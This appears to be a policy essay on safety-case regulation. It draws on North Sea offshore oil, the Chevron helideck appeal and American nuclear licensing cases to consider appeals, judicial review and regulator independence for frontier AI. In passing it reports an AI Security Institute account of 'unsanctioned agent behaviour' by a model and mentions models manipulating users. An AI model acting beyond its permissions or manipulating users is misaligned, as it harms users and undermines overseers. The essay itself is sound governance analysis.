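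The department was responsible for both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. But the energy secretary told Parliament that it had successfully prosecuted the platform's operator, Occidental, for some deficiencies (Hansard, 1990), which a fully captured regulator would probably not have done. The evidence fits poor assessment better than capture, although the department's other duties made capture likely. Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to HSE and requiring operators to write safety cases, and the government agreed.

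After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, many people urged the United States to copy this regime. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued against it in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), objecting above all to its secrecy. Only company managers, their consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative could see a complete safety case. American environmental permits, by contrast, are public. Academics and campaigners cannot point out that an official has accepted a bad argument if they cannot read it.

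Steinzor also thought that the British accepted too much risk. HSE's guidance set 1 in 1,000 as the highest yearly risk of death the industry should tolerate for a worker, and valued a life at £1m, while an American environmental agency used $8.8m. The comparison is somewhat unfair. Operators still have to reduce risks below the 1 in 1,000 limit where practicable, and Steinzor reports that HSE generally multiplied the £1m by six, which gives about $9.5m at the exchange rate she uses.

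Steinzor's evidence about results is stronger. HSE inspected 100 installations and found more than half in "poor" physical condition. It also tested the ventilation systems that keep smoke and gas out of a platform's refuge, and found some failure in 64% of the tests. She concluded that a safety case may help managers choose equipment without ensuring that anyone maintains it. But the audit is also evidence against regulatory capture, because HSE carried it out and published a damning result.

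Finally, Steinzor doubted that America would pay for the necessary officials. The country had 55 inspectors for about 3,500 offshore facilities. Britain had about one for every three installations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010). Investigators had also described the American regulator as a captive of the oil industry. Steinzor preferred compulsory "failsafe" equipment, public compliance documents and severe legal liability.

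Defenders of the British regime have answered most of these points, though not in direct reply to her. Hopkins says that safety cases do not replace specific rules, and that HSE had moved away from cost-benefit calculations towards good industry practice. Wilkinson, who helped develop the regime at HSE after Piper Alpha, rejects the suggestion that companies wanted safety cases because they were convenient. He says in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the regime came from Cullen's findings and made companies do more. HSE estimated that the regime would cost companies £1.2bn to £1.4bn by the end of 1995.

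Wilkinson accepts that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, so he argues that the regulator should challenge the document rigorously. Hopkins agrees, and adds that such a regulator needs highly educated staff who can talk to a company's risk managers as equals, and must pay them much more than regulators usually do.

Firm evidence that safety cases prevent disasters is hard to get because disasters are so rare. Hopkins cites a 2006 report for HSE that found "no direct evidence" that the equivalent regime for chemical plants was reducing the risk of major accidents, and said none would be expected for such rare events. He relies instead on the opinions of managers, workers and former regulators, most of whom think that safety cases help, though some have an interest in thinking so.

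Accident figures do not settle the dispute either. The Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* reported that William Reilly, who co-chaired the American commission on the oil spill, said the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that in the North Sea. Steinzor used drilling industry figures that show five deaths in American waters from 2007 to 2009 and one in European waters, over a similar number of working hours. But six deaths are too few to compare two systems of regulation, and the rate of injuries causing lost working time was higher in European waters.

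The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Steinzor thinks that America would not pay for a competent and independent regulator, and Hopkins thinks that a safety case regime without one will almost certainly fail. But neither Hopkins nor Wilkinson replies to the point about secrecy.

The British regime also showed signs of pressure. HSE had to accept a safety case for every existing installation by 30 November 1995, or the installation could no longer operate lawfully. Many operators could not finish their improvements in time, so HSE accepted their cases on the basis of continuing improvement programmes, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. That may well have been sensible, but it meant HSE accepted promised improvements in place of finished ones.

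Woolfson went further in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms*, claiming that the industry had effectively vetoed successive sets of regulations in its negotiations with HSE. He also noted that Tim Eggar, a former energy minister who had urged the industry to look for rules to remove, was leaving Parliament and already had two oil-related directorships. These points suggest influence over the rules, but do not show that an inspector accepted a bad safety case.

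### AI reviewers who need the developer's permission

HSE can refuse to accept a safety case if the operator withholds information. Most reviewers of frontier AI have had to ask the developer for access to the model, and this gives developers a power over their assessors that oil companies lack.

In spring 2026, European officials wanted to examine AI models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about its Mythos model without agreeing on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A Commission spokesperson praised OpenAI's transparency and would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for Mythos. The Commission could not yet require access from either company, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose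 models did not begin until August.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had better access but no firmer right to it, because developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

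Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico's unnamed sources. It also quotes a letter in which AISI's director said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to the Indian Express. The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its position after Narayan lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that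 a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

None of this shows that AISI has softened a finding. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the institute published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Every organisation outside the United States was excluded from access to the new model, which suggests a broader policy rather than a response to that account. Still, a tester who knows that access can stop at any time has a reason to describe a problem mildly, and without an agreed measurement of the danger, nobody outside could easily tell that the wording had changed.

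Ministers have a stake in access too. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release. The minister presented this as a sign of Britain's standing, so the government may not welcome an AISI report that puts that access at risk. The same minister said that the government was investing £500m in British AI firms. The government's position therefore resembles the double role of Japan's nuclear ministry, though less closely, because the most advanced models AISI tests come mainly from American companies.

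One proposed remedy is for governments to guarantee access for each other's reviewers, so that access no longer depends on commercial contracts. The University of Surrey describes this proposal in a paper about the events of June 2026, when American export licensing led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models. A treaty would protect AISI if a developer changed its mind, but less well if the American government did.

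### Safeguards, and what each would have caught

Separate funding matters mainly because it determines who can dismiss the assessor. ONR recovers most of its costs from the nuclear industry, but a company cannot withhold the charge or take its safety case to a cheaper regulator. The Boeing employees who did delegated work for the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work, and introduced penalties for managers who put undue pressure on them. For AI, a statutory levy could pay for outside reviewers, provided that developers did not choose their own. Funding alone would not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, because its advisers were paid to check the safety case and failed to do so.

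Limits on job moves address a different incentive. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and restricted staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The same rule would cause problems for frontier AI, because many of the people who know how to test a model learned to do so at a developer. A ban on hiring them might leave an agency honest but easily misled. A better compromise seems to be making officials wait before they join a company they have reviewed, and paying them the higher salaries that Hopkins recommends.

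Protected dissent would have helped most with the rudder cables, where specialists had already objected. If a manager must record an objection and answer it in writing, an auditor can later see who overruled whom. Protected dissent does little when everyone shares the same assumption, as they did about the Nimrod.

An outside advisory committee can challenge such a shared assumption because its members have not spent years on the project. In the United States, a statutory committee of reactor specialists reviews licence applications and publishes its advice. Japan also had a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, meant to check the main regulator's work, but the Diet's investigators criticised both. A committee may repeat the regulator's mistake if its members come from the same small profession and rely on the same company data.

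Publishing a safety case lets people whom a captured regulator usually leaves out examine it. If safety cases had been published, the oil industry critics Steinzor discusses could have looked for faults in them without needing to stay on good terms with the company. AI assessments are harder to publish in full because they may describe how to build a weapon or break into a network. An agency could still publish the reasons for its decision, the tests it wanted but did not get, and a note of what it removed.

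British practice falls short of this. AISI publishes a report on trends in AI, which found that every system tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass and that protection varied across companies. DSIT, the technology department, says in its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report "is not intended to make policy recommendations". When an MP asked which developers had given early access to their models, Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests. If the public does not know which models AISI has tested, it cannot easily notice when AISI loses access to one.

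Companies can influence numbers through their assumptions. This is a problem for people who want to replace judgement with numbers so that officials have less room to be lenient. Suppose an aircraft system fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and an analyst assumes that pilots will fail to recover from 1 in 10,000 of these failures. The calculated risk of a crash is one in a billion per flight hour, the usual limit for catastrophic failures. If pilots really fail to recover 1 time in 100, the true risk is 100 times the limit, even though the arithmetic is correct. Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction times had a similar effect on its analysis of MCAS.

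The North Sea had this problem as well. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that outside contractors often calculated the risk figures in safety cases, and that some managers doubted how far to rely on them. Yet HSE used figures from a sample of these safety cases as evidence that the new regime had reduced risk, so if the calculations were too optimistic, HSE overestimated the reduction.

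A numerical analysis is still easier to challenge than a general statement that the evidence is sufficient. The assumption about pilots is written down, so a critic who can read the analysis can change it and recalculate. This works only if the company or the regulator publishes the assumptions, or at least gives them to someone whose access the company cannot withdraw.

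## Can a company have a refusal decided again by someone else?

A company that thinks an official wrongly rejected its safety argument may want a merits appeal, in which a second body can hear evidence and form its own view of the risk.

How much an appeal adds depends on what evidence the second body may consider. If it can consider only what the official saw, it can correct bad reasoning but cannot supply missing facts. In a 2018 case about rusty stairs, the UK Supreme Court settled what evidence can be considered in appeals against British safety notices.

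### Chevron's helideck stairs

In April 2013 an HSE inspector, Mr Conner, visited a Chevron platform in the North Sea with three specialist colleagues. They thought corrosion had weakened the stairs and gratings to the helideck so badly that somebody might fall through. One inspector struck a panel with a fire axe to see how far it had corroded. Conner then served a prohibition notice, which orders a company to stop an activity that the inspector believes risks serious personal injury.

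According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), Chevron appealed in May and had the metalwork removed and tested in July. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except the panel the inspector had hit, and nobody could establish how strong that panel had originally been.

The employment tribunal that heard the appeal would have kept the notice, with some changes, if it had considered only the evidence the inspector had or should have had. Once it took the metal tests into account, it found that there had been no risk of serious injury and cancelled the notice.

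HSE lost its first appeal against that decision, in Scotland's Inner House. But the English Court of Appeal had taken HSE's view of the law in an earlier case, *Rotary Yorkshire*. According to Local Government Lawyer, an inspector in that case had seen exposed conductors behind a high-voltage switchboard, and the company could not prove that they were electrically dead until somebody tested them the next day. The Supreme Court had to choose between the two courts' approaches.

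Both sides agreed that a tribunal must form its own view of the facts, with due regard to the inspector's expertise, and must consider the risk as it was at the time of the notice. They disagreed only about whether it could use evidence that emerged later.

HSE argued that an inspector may be acting in an emergency and can only go by the facts available. In *Rotary Yorkshire*, Lord Justice Laws had worried that later evidence might seem to discredit a notice the inspector had a duty to serve. HSE also feared longer and more expensive appeals. It said that if later tests convinced an inspector, it would not enforce the notice. It argued that the notice could stay on the public register because it had been justified when the inspector served it.

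On the other side, the Scottish judges had said that an appeal on the facts must let a company prove that the inspector got them wrong. There was also a practical difficulty, because an inspector cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately, even if new evidence completely changes the inspector's mind. Without a successful appeal, the company might have to make unnecessary repairs and would still risk prosecution and damage to its reputation.

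Lady Black, writing for a unanimous court, decided for Chevron. She held that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal had to decide whether the stairs were dangerous in April 2013 and could use relevant evidence from any date. She added that this was no criticism of the inspector, who might feel freer to act knowing that an appeal could correct a mistake. People remain protected until the appeal is decided, because breaching a prohibition notice is a crime even if a tribunal later cancels it.

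### Evidence that arrives after the decision

Suppose that in March a regulator refuses to allow the release of an AI model because the model might help somebody make a pathogen. In June, better tests show that the March version could not do so. If the law followed *Chevron*, the company could rely on those tests in an appeal, but not on a safeguard it had added in May, because the safeguard changes the model and is not evidence about the March version. The regulator could also use later tests, for example if they revealed a dangerous ability that everybody had missed.

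In the stairs case, a laboratory could measure in July how strong the steel had been in April, but no test can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Better tests may narrow the disagreement, but the tribunal would still have to judge how much they prove. A refusal also prevents the company from collecting some kinds of evidence, such as the weeks of public use that partly reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6.

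*Chevron* also concerns notices, where the tribunal asks whether a risk existed. An official who refuses a safety case has usually decided instead that the company failed to show its system was safe enough. The company's argument may have been inadequate at the time of the refusal even if the model later turns out to be harmless, so a second body would need to know whether it is judging the argument or the model.

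### Which British decisions a company can appeal

Chevron appealed under section 24 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, *Appeal against improvement or prohibition notice*. A company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which can cancel, keep or modify the notice. These tribunals mostly hear disputes between workers and employers, and according to HSE's *Employment tribunals*, they now deal with these appeals much like any other claim. The Act allows expert assessors to be appointed to help.

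A prohibition notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, which gives a company a deadline to fix a breach of the law. HSE's *Notice of appeal* tells inspectors that if a tribunal puts the appeal on hold while a prosecution goes ahead, the conditions that led to the notice may continue past the original deadline.

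Offshore operators have a separate right of appeal under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. A company can appeal to the Secretary of State if the regulator refuses to accept its safety case, orders it to revise one or suspends one. The Secretary of State must appoint somebody else to decide the appeal, and the regulator's decision stands in the meantime. If either side asks for a hearing, it takes place in private, with witnesses and cross-examination.

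This review is only partly independent. For these safety cases, the 2015 regulations define the regulator as HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, so the Secretary of State shares responsibility for the refusal and also chooses the person who reviews it. The regulations also give no right of appeal against a decision to accept a safety case, so a worker who thinks the regulator accepted a bad one would have to challenge it another way.

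The minister makes the final decision on explosives licence appeals. In 2026 Faldingworth Defence Limited appealed after HSE changed the licence for the company's site in Lincolnshire. HSE's *Public Notice of an appeal by Faldingworth Defence Limited* (2026) lists the company's grounds, which include that nothing material had changed at the site, that HSE was wrongly enforcing the required distances between explosives and other things, and that HSE's action was disproportionate. The minister appointed a senior barrister, Andrew Kinnier KC, to hear the appeal over five days in August and recommend an outcome. Members of the public could attend or apply to speak. This process is more open than an offshore appeal, but the decision is made by a politician, who may have other reasons for wanting a site to operate.

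In Northern Ireland, a specialist tribunal decides appeals over asbestos and petroleum licences, according to NIJAC's *Health and Safety Appeals Tribunal of Northern Ireland*.

An operator refused a nuclear site licence appears to have no merits appeal and would probably have to seek judicial review. When Parliament created a general right to appeal licensing decisions in section 44 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, it expressly excluded nuclear site licences. Parliament removed that exclusion in 2013, probably because the same reform moved nuclear regulation into a separate legal scheme, which left the exclusion with no purpose. The removal is unlikely to have given operators a right of appeal, because it was made in a schedule called *Minor and consequential amendments relating to Part 3*.

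### Licensing boards in America and limited review in Australia

The United States gives nuclear licensing disputes to people with technical training. The Atomic Energy Act allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to appoint licensing boards of three members, one experienced in legal procedure and two with technical or other suitable qualifications. A company facing refusal can ask for a hearing. So can other people whose interests the licence may affect, including opponents who think the NRC's staff are being too lenient. But the boards are part of the NRC, and its commissioners can review their decisions. A hearing is often part of the original licensing process, so it is not always an appeal in the British sense.

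In 2008, Australia introduced a narrower kind of appeal for decisions about energy networks, called "limited merits review". It was meant to streamline appeals, according to the Regulatory Policy Institute's *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals* (2013), whose contributors reviewed the system for Australian governments. A tribunal could correct certain errors but generally had to work from the material the regulator had used, so a company in Chevron's position would have had trouble introducing its metal tests. Parliament abolished the system in 2017 after ministers complained that network companies were using it to raise prices. These decisions were about economics rather than safety, but they suggest that restricting the evidence does not stop well-funded companies from appealing when they have something to gain.

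### How often companies appeal, and why they may not

British companies rarely appealed against safety notices in the first years of the 1974 Act. Hansard's *HC Deb 02 May 1984 vol 59 cc168-9W* (1984) gives the figures:

| Year | Notices | Appeals | Appeals upheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1975 | 7,599 | 30 | 0 |
| 1979 | 17,191 | 100 | 6 |
| 1982 | 15,986 | 220 | 11 |
| All years, 1975–82 | 110,040 | 868 | 47 |

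Over the eight years, companies appealed against fewer than 1 notice in 100 and won about 1 appeal in 18. The other notices were not necessarily right, since some companies may have accepted a mistaken notice because complying was cheaper than appealing.

The figures also predate *Chevron*. Malcolm Gunnyeon, a lawyer, wrote in *HSE appeals* (2018) that notices had been hard to overturn even when a company could show there had been no risk. The success rate may well have risen since, though recent appeals have gone both ways. Employment tribunals cancelled a prohibition notice in *Clancy Docwra Limited v Health and Safety Executive*, after a four-day hearing in 2023, but upheld all four notices that the company had challenged in *Nemein Limited v Health and Safety Executive*. HSE issued more than 4,400 notices in 2024/25.

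*The Appointment of Small Businesses Appeals Champions* (2014), by BIS, the former business department, reports a government survey of smaller businesses about regulators of all kinds. Of those that had disagreed with a regulator's decision, 63% had never appealed. Among businesses that did not appeal, 46% said there was no point, 19% had not had enough time and 10% thought it too expensive. Medium-sized businesses were more likely to appeal than the smallest ones.

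Chemical companies told the government they feared that challenging a decision would upset local inspectors, and they doubted that managers would overturn a colleague's judgement. One summary called this kind of review "asking the police to police themselves". The companies also feared that a long dispute would increase the fees the regulator charged them. The department found that HSE's hazardous chemicals experts both made decisions and considered challenges to them, because so few people had the expertise.

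An AI developer could afford the lawyers to challenge a refusal, but it would have to return to the same regulator with every new model. It might reasonably prefer running another test to spending months arguing that the regulator had judged badly.

Publicity can discourage an appeal or encourage one. A public hearing may draw attention to a little-known safety problem. But HSE waits until an appeal ends before adding a notice to its public register, and leaves it off if the company wins. HSE told the Supreme Court that keeping a notice off the register was a very common reason to appeal. Chevron removed the disputed metal within three months of the notice but continued the case until 2018. The company had won at the tribunal in 2014, as its solicitors explain in a note on vLex, and HSE's further appeals took up most of the time.

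### An appeals body for frontier AI

The strongest reason to let AI developers appeal is that a refusal may otherwise depend on which reviewer read the safety case. The relevant tests are also improving, so a tribunal a few months later might know more than the regulator did. Some participants at government workshops on economic regulation, reported by BIS, argued that young markets particularly need appeals on the merits. The consultancy Oxera argues that the threat of losing an appeal encourages regulators to get decisions right first time.

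The threat of appeal could also encourage AI safety regulators to be too lenient. If only refused companies can appeal, an agency can avoid every appeal by accepting every safety case. Allowing outsiders to appeal against acceptances would give the agency a reason to avoid wrong acceptances as well as wrong refusals, but the outsiders would need access to the evidence.

Appeals also take up staff time. The Communications Consumer Panel, arguing for narrower appeals in telecoms, said regulators could do more for consumers if they had fewer intensive appeals to defend. An AI agency might have only a few people who understand a particular test, and they could not assess new models while defending an earlier refusal.

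Finding good judges for the appeals is probably harder than paying for them. Suppose a regulator refuses 100 models, of which 80 are dangerous and 20 are safe. Every company appeals, and the second body decides each case from scratch and is as likely to be right about a safe model as about a dangerous one.

| Appeal arrangement | Safe models still refused | Dangerous models released | Total mistakes |
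|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No appeal | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Second body is right 90% of the time | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Second body is right 70% of the time | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The appeal body that is right 90% of the time halves the number of mistakes, but it releases eight dangerous models that the regulator had stopped. If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one, the appeals make things worse. To avoid this, the body would have to be right almost 98% of the time. A body that gave weight to the regulator's expertise, as the tribunal in *Chevron* had to, would probably do better than these figures. It would still need members who could recognise a bad test, and many of the people who can do that work for a developer or the regulator.

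Like the American boards, an AI appeals body could include technical members, perhaps borrowed from universities or from regulators in other countries. These members should have no recent ties to the developer or to the officials who made the decision. It seems possible to find enough of them for a few appeals a year, though there may be nobody among them who knows the particular model well.

Secret evidence would cause other difficulties. A refusal might rest on instructions for making a weapon, intelligence about an attacker, or a weakness the regulator found in a competitor's model. The developer will usually know what its own model produced, so a closed hearing may be enough for weapon instructions. But the developer cannot answer intelligence or a competitor's secrets without seeing them. The rules for offshore appeals exclude evidence if giving it would be against the public interest,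 and a similar rule could leave an AI appeals body without the main reason for a refusal. British courts sometimes let a security-cleared lawyer see secret evidence and argue on behalf of a party who cannot see it. This is better than excluding the evidence, but the lawyer may be unable to ask the developer's engineers whether it is wrong.

A refusal should also stay in force during the appeal, as a prohibition notice does. If an appeal suspended it, the developer could publish the model's files for anyone to download, and winning the appeal would no longer help the regulator. The disadvantage for the developer is that the model may be out of date before the appeal ends. The tribunal heard the Clancy Docwra appeal about 11 months after the apparent date of the notice, but only a few months separated the European talks about access to Anthropic's Mythos from the release of Mythos 5.1.

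A late ruling can still be useful if the same dispute is likely to come up again. Chevron had removed the stairs long before its case was decided, but the ruling changed how tribunals treat evidence about every later notice. A developer might likewise appeal over an old model to establish that a regulator had misunderstood a kind of test the developer intended to keep using. If it only wanted to release that one model, it would probably do better to improve the safety case and resubmit it.

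## How closely will a court examine a technical safety judgement?

A company with no right of appeal can usually only ask a court for judicial review, as can an outsider who thinks a regulator accepted a weak safety argument. The judge decides whether the official acted lawfully, and looks mostly at the material the official had at the time. The tribunal that cancelled HSE's notice against Chevron relied on metal tests done three months after the notice, which a court in judicial review would normally refuse to consider.

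### Grounds for quashing a decision

Courts in many countries can quash (cancel) a safety decision on roughly the same five grounds, though the names vary. Suppose a regulator allows the release of an AI model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, and a campaign group asks a court to quash the decision. The group might argue that the regulator:

- applied the wrong legal test, for example by asking whether the model was safer than its competitors when the law required it to be safe enough
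- considered something irrelevant, such as the developer's plan to build a data centre nearby, or ignored something relevant, such as deliberate misuse
- followed an unfair procedure, for example by not consulting people whom the law required it to consult
- gave no adequate reasons
- reached an irrational decision, meaning one that no reasonable regulator could have reached on the evidence

A judge can apply the first four grounds without knowing how dangerous the model is. Irrationality is harder to prove when nobody can measure the risk. If ten specialists' estimates of the yearly chance of a catastrophe range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the regulator will be able to cite a respectable specialist in support of almost any decision.

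Judges also tend to leave technical judgements to the officials who made them, which lawyers call deference. In Britain, deference can help a regulator even against a minister. FTB Chambers, whose barristers acted for ONR, reports that the Secretary of State conceded a case about development near a nuclear installation. He accepted that a decision-maker should give ONR's opinion considerable weight and needs "cogent reasons" to depart from it. Because he conceded, no judge ruled on the point.

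### Who can sue

A company whose safety case is refused plainly has an interest in the decision, but outsiders have to show that they have one. British courts ask for a "sufficient interest" and fairly readily accept that campaign groups have it, while German claimants generally have to show that the decision may have infringed a right of their own. American federal courts require a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. Congress has excluded most export control decisions from ordinary review, whoever brings the challenge.

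An outsider who wants a hearing about an American nuclear licence must raise at least one admissible "contention". This is a specific dispute about something the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide, supported by references or expert opinion. The outsider can go to a federal appeals court only after the NRC makes its final decision. The United States has 13 of these courts, called circuits, and one circuit's rulings do not bind the others.

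The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) shows how narrow this route can be. A private citizen, the Sierra Club and a local group asked for a hearing on eight objections to a plan to store used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The NRC's licensing board agreed to hear only one, about the plant owner's finances. The judges noted that the NRC's rules are "specific and demanding" towards people who ask for a hearing but "demand far less of the NRC", which did not have to address each of their arguments when it turned them down.

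People who live near a reactor can argue that it endangers them in particular. But if an AI model exposes everyone in the world to the same small risk, a court that looks for a particular injury may decide that nobody can sue. A legislature could avoid this by stating in the statute who may challenge a regulator's decision to accept a safety argument.

### Predictions at the frontiers of science

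American agencies that want a court to defer to them usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider the environmental effects of nuclear waste whenever it licensed a reactor. To avoid repeating the argument each time, it adopted a standard table of figures, in which it assumed that buried waste would release nothing once the repository was sealed. The NRC admitted that water might get in and carry radioactive material out, and it called the evidence that a suitable site would be found "tentative but favorable". It still told its licensing boards to use zero.

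An appeals court struck down the rule because it kept the uncertainty from ever affecting a decision about a particular plant. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none, for three reasons. The NRC had made the assumption for a limited purpose, not to choose a site or a method of disposal. It had been cautious elsewhere in the table, assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape in the 6 to 20 years before the repository closed. And it was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

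The third reason is the best known, but the judges relied heavily on what the NRC had disclosed. It had described the main uncertainties, referred readers to staff studies, and explained why it thought the uncertainties would not change any individual licensing decision. The judges also found it significant that two commissioners who disliked the zero figure had still stressed its limited purpose. No party seriously disputed that zero release was the more likely outcome. The case therefore gives a regulator good protection if it states its doubts and explains why it went ahead, but less if it leaves those doubts out.

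Less than three weeks later, the Supreme Court showed that deference has limits, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm. The federal road safety agency had cancelled a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency reasoned that most manufacturers would fit belts that people could detach, so the benefits were uncertain. The Court overturned the cancellation because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. It also held that an agency cannot justify a decision just by pointing to substantial uncertainty, but must explain what the evidence shows and why it leads to the decision.

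These two rulings are reasonably consistent. For frontier AI, an official could probably defend either accepting or rejecting a safety argument despite deep uncertainty, but would have to show that they had considered the obvious alternatives, such as releasing the model to a small group first.

### Cost and "adequate protection"

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) requires American reactor operators to provide "adequate protection" whatever it costs. Under a 1985 NRC rule, owners of existing reactors generally had to add safety equipment only if the benefits justified the cost, with exceptions for measures needed for adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the NRC could never consider cost.

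The judges disagreed with that but struck down the rule anyway. Its wording alone might have been upheld, but the NRC had published an explanation showing that it meant to consider cost when deciding how much protection was adequate. The judges held that the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC consider cost only for improvements beyond adequate protection. They did not have to judge how dangerous any reactor was.

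The NRC rewrote the rule to say that it would ignore cost when defining or enforcing adequate protection. The campaign group sued again, arguing that the rule needed "objective criteria" to separate the measures that adequate protection requires from optional improvements, because otherwise officials could still consider cost. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule without such criteria in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), but left the group free to challenge how the NRC applied it.

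The group's worry was reasonable. An official who privately thinks a measure is too expensive can conclude that protection is already adequate, and a court will have trouble showing that cost was the real reason unless the official wrote that down, as the NRC had in 1987.

For 40 years, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine named after a 1984 case involving Chevron (not the helideck case). The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

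The change affects safety judgements less than it might seem. The Supreme Court noted that the law still requires deferential review of policymaking and factfinding. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a summary from an environmental law group, adds that Congress may still give agencies discretion. It can do so with flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", according to a passage of the judgment that the Cato Institute quotes. "Adequate" looks similarly flexible. The 1987 decision would probably also survive, because the D.C. Circuit treated the cost question as purely legal and did not defer to the NRC's answer.

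If Congress required AI developers to have "adequate" safeguards, the regulator would have considerable discretion to decide what was adequate. But a judge would decide, without deferring to the regulator, whether the statute covered a given kind of harm, such as a model manipulating its users.

### A risk nobody could calculate

The dispute at Diablo Canyon comes closest to the problem of catastrophic AI risk. In December 2001 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), applied to store used fuel there in up to 140 steel and concrete casks. Opponents wanted the NRC to consider what would happen if terrorists attacked the storage site. They relied mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of a decision without requiring a particular decision.

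The NRC refused, for four reasons:

- An attack was too far removed from the decision to license the store.
- Nobody could determine the risk, so any analysis was likely to be meaningless.
- NEPA does not require an agency to study the worst case.
- A public process was no place to discuss security.

In 2006 the Ninth Circuit rejected all four. On the second, the judges held that the NRC could study the likely methods of attack, the weapons, the weak points of the store and the resulting release of radioactivity without knowing the probability of an attack. "Precise quantification is therefore beside the point," they wrote. They also distinguished the range of likely effects of a successful attack, which the opponents wanted studied, from the most extreme effects imaginable.

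The NRC's own conduct had weakened its argument that the risk of an attack was too speculative to study. Since 1977 it had required nuclear plants to defend themselves against a specified attack, with an assumed number of attackers and particular weapons. After 11 September 2001 it had begun a "top to bottom" security review. It had also proposed a policy in 1983 that involved relying on expert judgement where data were scarce, expressed either as subjective probabilities or as qualitative assessments.

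The NRC had also based its refusal on a general point of law that applied to every plant, which meant it did not have to hear evidence about attacks on Diablo Canyon. But judges defer less to agencies on legal questions than on technical ones, so the NRC had given up much of the deference it might otherwise have received.

According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, PG&E asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the NRC must consider a risk that is not "sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Court declined to hear the case.

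The opponents' victory was limited. They lost their claims under the Atomic Energy Act, including one for a hearing on security at the whole plant. The judges did not find the casks unsafe, and they left the NRC free to reach the same decision after a proper study.

The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011) describes how NRC staff studied the risk of an attack. They used information from police and intelligence agencies to choose the attacks they considered plausible, then estimated how much radiation the nearest resident would receive. Even for the most severe of these attacks, they expected the dose to be well below 5 rem, the normal annual limit for an American nuclear worker. They could not readily calculate the probability of an attack, but wrote that it could be "qualitatively assessed to be acceptable".

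The opponents suspected that the doses were so small because the staff had left out the worst plausible attack, in which somebody sets fire to the fuel and its zirconium casing. They could not check this because the list of attacks was secret. They asked for a closed hearing and access to the secret documents, but the NRC refused.

The same three judges who had ruled against the NRC in 2006 now upheld its decision. They held that no statute entitled the opponents to a closed hearing. They doubted the NRC's claim that hearing arguments about so many possible attacks would be impractical, but found that it could reasonably conclude that the danger of sharing the secret information outweighed the benefit. They also accepted that the staff knew about the fire scenario and had told the commissioners that it did not change their conclusion.

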